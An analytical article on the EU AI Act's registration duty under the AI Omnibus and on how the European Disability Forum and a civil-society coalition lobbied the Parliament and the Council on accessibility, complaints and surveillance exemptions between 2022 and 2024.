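The Parliament and the Council both restored the duty in their positions but reduced what providers had to enter. EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), an open letter of 15 April, welcomed the restoration and asked for the missing details back. The request failed, and the final AI Omnibus deletes two items from the form for exempted systems: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available.

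A provider must still give its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the Article 6(3) condition it relies on. A reader can see that a provider claims its hiring software performs only a "narrow procedural task", but not the reasons for that claim. Authorities can request the full assessment, but Article 49 does not give the public that right. Without the list of countries, it will also be difficult to compare exemptions between member states. Such comparison was the first benefit of registration listed in the February letter.

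In the recitals, the European Union's legislators agreed with the campaigners that registration "remains crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but they wanted to make it cheaper and more proportionate. The European Disability Forum called the outcome a weaker but still important layer of transparency. This is fair, because an authority or campaigner who knows that a system exists can at least start asking questions. The deletion also left a small drafting error, because Article 49(4) still requires providers of exempted police and migration systems to list countries under point 9 of the form, a point that no longer exists.

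### When does registration start?

The database is not running yet. Henning (2026) reported on 28 July, in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, that the Commission would not establish it until the second half of 2027. The Commission has a trial site, and the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains who will have to register and which documents they will need.

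The legal starting date is less clear. The AI Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register, Article 49, is in Section 5. The law firm Steptoe notes that duties the Omnibus does not specifically address keep their existing dates. On a literal reading, the duty to register has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, even though providers have no working database to register in.

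But as with the right to an explanation, it is doubtful that any system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk before the postponed classification rules apply on 2 December 2027. It is also doubtful that any system can be exempted before then, because the exemption filter is one of those rules. According to the trial site, providers of high-risk systems will also need a copy of their EU declaration of conformity, in which they declare that a system meets requirements that do not apply yet. It is therefore more workable to read the duty to register as starting in December 2027, although the legislators could have settled the question with one line in the Omnibus.

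Even then, the database may have large gaps, because the transitional rule for older systems appears to cover registration too. If the design stays the same, the welfare office may not have to register a program it already uses until August 2030, and the provider of the recruiter's existing software may never have to register it.

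## How did EDF and the coalition lobby the Parliament and the Council?

The coalition took its demands on complaints, the register and many other issues to the legislators in six joint texts between May 2022 and December 2023. EDF's name is on five of them. Noori was working at EDF by the time the last four appeared.

| Date | Addressed to | EDF's part | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2022 | Members of the Parliament | Co-author | A section of its own |
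| 17 October 2022 | Czech presidency of the Council and EU ministers | Signatory | Demanded for all AI systems |
| 19 April 2023 | Members of the Parliament | Drafter | First demand on the list |
| 12 July 2023 | Parliament, Council and Commission | Drafter | Demanded for all AI systems |
| 23 October 2023 | The Parliament's two rapporteurs | Absent | Not mentioned |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament, Council and Commission | Signatory | Not mentioned |

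### A scorecard and a letter in 2022

In the Parliament, a rapporteur drafts the position on a proposal and negotiates it with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, because the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees shared the file. They released their draft on 20 April 2022. Two weeks later, in Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022), EDF and eight other organisations compared the draft with the coalition's nine goals from November 2021.

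They welcomed a right for individuals to complain, a duty to tell people when a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them, and a duty on public authorities to register their high-risk systems. They were less happy with the ban on crime prediction, which stopped the police from predicting which people would offend, but arguably not from predicting which neighbourhoods would have crime. The draft had no fundamental rights impact assessment, no right to an explanation and no role for public interest organisations in enforcement, and it did not require private companies to register their use of AI. The organisations found no improvement on accessibility.

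By June 2023 the Parliament's text had filled some of these gaps, with impact assessments, explanations and accessibility rules for high-risk systems.

The coalition next lobbied the Council, which the Czech Republic chaired in the second half of 2022. The Czech Republic was preparing the Council's position, and on 17 October the coalition wrote to Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitisation, and to the other ministers responsible. The letter has ten signatories in Fair Trials' *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022) and eleven in Amnesty International's copy (2022), which adds Amnesty Tech. European Disability Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Act needs to protect human rights* gives the number of signatories as twelve but lists eleven.

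Half of the letter repeats the coalition's general demands. The other half is more practical, because the signatories went through the Czech draft and proposed a remedy for each fault they found. They wanted the Council to:

- delete the filter;
- delete the exemptions from registration for police and migration authorities;
- exempt only systems outside the scope of EU law, in place of a blanket exemption for national security;
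- keep the Commission's broad definition of AI;
- keep the requirement that national authorities employ enough permanent staff who understand fundamental rights.

The Dutch system SyRI gave EDF and the coalition a good example for their argument about the definition of AI. It drew up risk profiles of people and consisted of a spreadsheet and a script. If the Act covered only systems with "a certain level of autonomy", as the Council proposed, software this simple could fall outside it and still do serious harm.

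The ministers settled their position seven weeks later and kept the filter, the police exemptions and the national security exemption. The signatories credited the Council with letting individuals complain, but that right was already in the draft they were criticising, so it cannot have resulted from their letter.

### Two statements in 2023

The coalition lobbied the Parliament again before its vote. Aszódi (2023), in *Civil society statement*, published the new demands for AlgorithmWatch on 19 April. According to the European Disability Forum's copy, more than 70 organisations signed the statement and EDF helped draft it. Accessibility for all AI systems moved from sixth of nine goals in 2021 to first, ahead of the rights to information, complaint and remedy. The drafters also asked that deployers involve civil society and affected people in each impact assessment, and that EU companies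 follow the same rules when their systems affect people outside the EU.

As the trilogues began, the coalition addressed a statement to all three institutions, and EDF again helped draft it. EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people’s rights* (2023) dates the statement 12 July. It is usually attributed to 150 organisations, but the number is slightly lower. The list in Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* has 150 entries, and ECNL and the German association D64 each appear twice.

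Most of the demands were the same as in April, but the drafters now named their opponents. They called on negotiators to reject the Council's exemption for national security and remove the exceptions it had introduced for police and migration control. They also added a section on resisting lobbying by large technology companies, in which they asked for clear duties on providers of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, so that the burden would not fall on smaller firms that build on those models.

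### Why the coalition defended the Parliament's text

Once the trilogues began, the coalition could no longer ask a friendly member to table an amendment. Much of the work took place in closed technical meetings. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and Council negotiators hold more technical meetings* (2023) listed nine between 7 November and 4 December.

Outsiders had little way of knowing what was being offered in these meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, obtained papers from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests and relied partly on them for its investigation *Byte by byte* (2023). The papers showed that Meta had sent member states a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' own working table. Three columns gave the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, and Meta put its own wording where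 the negotiators would have entered their draft agreement. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that rights groups lacked the staff and money to compete with work of this kind.

Campaigners could call for keeping the Parliament's text even if they had not seen the latest compromise. This demand also matched most of what the coalition wanted, since the Parliament had adopted most of the bans the coalition supported and the Council had added most of the exemptions it opposed. The filter was an exception because both institutions had added one, so the coalition asked for the Commission's original rule.

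A weakness of this approach was that the July statement asked for organisations to have a right to complain without pointing out that the Council's text already offered it.

Amnesty International's *Open Letter* (2023), sent to Benifei and Tudorache on 23 October 2023, the day before a trilogue, defended the Parliament's mandate. The signatories urged them to keep the bans on biometric mass surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, the ban on exporting such systems, and the impact assessments. They warned that without these protections "two and a half years of work" would have been for nothing.

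Twelve organisations signed the letter, but EDF did not. Nor did four other drafters of the July statement: Bits of Freedom, the Hermes Center, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and PICUM. EDF may have stayed out because the letter dealt mainly with police, migration and national security, and did not cover accessibility or complaints. But PICUM works on migration and did not sign either, so a short deadline is just as likely an explanation.

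All thirteen July drafters signed the letter of 8 December. Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023) reproduces it with the names of 70 organisations and 34 individuals. The last trilogue was already under way, and the negotiators reached their deal that night. The signatories accused member states of trying to legalise discriminatory police AI and said that emotion recognition rested on "racist and ableist premises". The individuals were mostly academics and a few well-known figures such as Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. Noori is not among them, but EDF signed as an organisation.

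### EDF's own campaign for accessibility

The coalition followed EDF on accessibility, and its joint statements link to EDF's amendments on the subject. EDF wanted binding accessibility requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk level, in line with the European Accessibility Act. This 2019 directive requires certain products and services, such as smartphones, cash machines and online shops, to be accessible.

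EDF gave several reasons for applying accessibility requirements to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It argued that a system that is harmless for most people can become high-risk for a disabled person who cannot operate it. In an October 2023 explainer, it added that developers with disabilities need accessible tools to work on AI, and that activists need them to assess its risks. But "all AI systems" includes spam filters and other software that runs in the background, so a workable rule would probably have had to be limited to systems that people operate or read.

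EDF's board put the demand into a resolution in Stockholm on 1 April 2023, the day after EDF's conference on AI there. The *Resolution on the EU Artificial intelligence Act* (2023) also called for a right for civil society to complain on behalf of individuals. As in 2021, EDF wanted some bans that the coalition did not, including bans on most uses of AI in policing and migration control and on systems that determine access to essential services.

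The board also asked for public funding for projects led by disability organisations. In their interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Noori and Uldry explained why such involvement is needed, using the example of gloves that are supposed to translate sign language by tracking the hands. Several inventors have won prizes for such gloves, but Noori and Uldry said they are of no use to deaf people because facial expressions and the tilt of the neck and upper body carry about 70% of the message. Politicians may still come to believe that a machine can replace interpreters.

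EDF's main result was mandatory accessibility for high-risk systems. In the same interview, they said EDF convinced the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs to add it "about 3 days before the vote", through "hard work and some miracles". They did not specify whether they meant the vote in the Parliament's two lead committees on 11 May or the plenary vote on 14 June.

EDF's push for accessibility was probably aimed at the committee vote rather than the plenary. Agence Europe's *European Disability Forum calls on MEPs to ensure accessibility of artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that on Monday 8 May, three days before the committees voted, EDF publicly asked their members to put accessibility into the Parliament's position. Rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs also do most of their bargaining over a text before the committee vote. By the plenary, EDF was instead complaining that the political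 groups had tabled no amendment to extend the accessibility rule to all AI systems.

The European Disability Forum (EDF) won a binding rule in May, but on 14 June it published a statement saying that the Parliament had missed its chance. It also regretted that the Parliament had not banned AI for profiling people in asylum and migration procedures. It welcomed the duties on providers of models such as ChatGPT, partly because disabled people are more likely to be victims of fraud and disinformation.

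During the trilogues, EDF kept asking for medium-risk and low-risk systems to be included. Neither institution had proposed this, so it was unlikely to succeed. Noori and Uldry described the immediate challenge more modestly as getting the member states to accept the Parliament's rule for high-risk systems.

EDF and the coalition succeeded in getting an accessibility duty into the final Act. Article 16(l) obliges providers to ensure that high-risk systems comply with accessibility requirements, in accordance with the European Accessibility Act and an older directive on public bodies' websites and apps. The duty applies only to providers, although the October 2022 letter had asked for one on deployers too. The reference to the two directives also leaves some doubt about whether the duty covers systems outside their scope. A recruitment program for employers, for example, is not obviously a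 consumer product, so its provider could argue that neither directive sets requirements for it.

The European Disability Forum (EDF) called the outcome a "partial win" in its statement *AI Act agreement*, which its project page dates to March 2024. The European Union of the Deaf repeated the phrase in *Historic Moment as the EU Parliament adopts the first ever piece* (2024) and called the accountability and transparency rules for high-risk AI too weak.

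### What Noori said and did

Little has been published about Noori's own part in the lobbying. EDF's president, Yannis Vardakastanis, spoke for it publicly in May 2023 and March 2024, and the March statement lists Noori only as a contact. Noori and Uldry gave a joint account of the late change but didn't say who met whom. They named EDRi, Amnesty Tech, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch as EDF's close partners, and said the groups advised each other and backed each other's positions.

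The coalition's April 2024 analysis of the final text names Noori as one of eleven contributors. EDF's *How to advocate for disability-inclusive AI* summarises the launch of his guide to the Act that October, where he spoke. He credited advocacy by EDF and by digital rights organisations such as EDRi and ECNL with helping to get the accessibility and transparency requirements into the Act, whereas EDF's explainer of October 2023 had described this achievement as "suggested by us". He also said that the requirements should extend to general-purpose and low-risk AI.

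### The coalition's verdict of April 2024

In the analysis of 3 April 2024, published by Amnesty International, the coalition judged the Act against the demands of July 2023. It claimed three successes, each with a reservation: accessibility for high-risk systems, transparency duties for deployers, and fundamental rights impact assessments. At the last stage, for example, negotiators had removed the duty to involve affected people and civil society in the assessments.

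EDF and the coalition lost most on state surveillance, the subject of the last two letters. The Act kept the national security exemption. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, but police and migration authorities may use it. It only partly bans predictive policing and live facial recognition in public, and it does not ban facial recognition on recorded footage. Companies may still export systems that are illegal in the EU. AI in the EU's large migration databases does not have to comply with the Act until 2030.

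The coalition said the Act did not let public interest organisations complain, but Article 85 does. Milla Vidina of Equinet took a similar view at EDF's launch event, saying that an identifiable affected party must make the complaint. The wording of Article 85 does not support this, but if experts read it so narrowly, some authorities may too.

### How much did the lobbying change?

Most claims of success come from the campaigners or their funder. The European AI & Society Fund (2023) reported that all its grantees had significantly increased their capacity, but based this on the grantees' own reflections from April 2023, before the Parliament had voted.

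Industry had more access to legislators than civil society did. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament had registered in 2023, up to mid-October. Industry and trade associations accounted for 185 of them and civil society for about one in ten. Of 97 meetings with senior Commission officials, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory is not neutral, since it signed the July statement, and it categorised the lobbyists itself. But the Parliament data come from public records, and reclassifying a few disputed cases would not close the gap. *Beyond Code* (2024), a student research project at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, also found that technical discussions and private-sector influence kept civil society at a disadvantage.

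Meetings are a poor measure of results, though. Much of the industry lobbying that Corporate Europe Observatory described concerned general-purpose models, not complaints or accessibility. The coalition blamed industry for the filter, but in December 2023 it blamed mainly governments for the police exemptions. Its record fits that division, since it did best on demands that had little effect on powerful opponents' interests.

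Academic research has not yet settled how civil society shaped the Act. Palmiotto (2025), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, traces how the protection of fundamental rights was strengthened and weakened during the negotiations. Fenner (2026), in *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, describes civil society as having little room for influence and finds a split between digital rights groups and newer organisations concerned with existential risks from AI. EDRi's Ella Jakubowska reflected this split when she warned disability advocates at EDF's launch event against allying with groups that focus only on existential threats. In an earlier abstract, Fenner noted that there was little empirical work on civil society's influence on the Act.

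The timing of the drafts is some evidence that the coalition had influence. The coalition asked for public authorities to register their AI systems, and five months later, in April 2022, the rapporteurs proposed this. The Council adopted a version that December. The rapporteurs' draft did not include impact assessments, but the Parliament's position a year later did. However, others supported similar measures. The coalition noted in its May 2022 assessment that Dutch members of parliament had already backed mandatory human rights assessments for AI. On redress, BEUC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked for similar rights, and the GDPR already provided a model.

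EDF's claim about accessibility is stronger. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the rapporteurs' draft included the accessibility rule. EDF had pressed for it since before the Act existed, and it appeared in the Parliament's text around the time of EDF's final appeal. But the account of the last three days comes from EDF, and there is no matching account from Benifei, Tudorache or any of the shadow rapporteurs.
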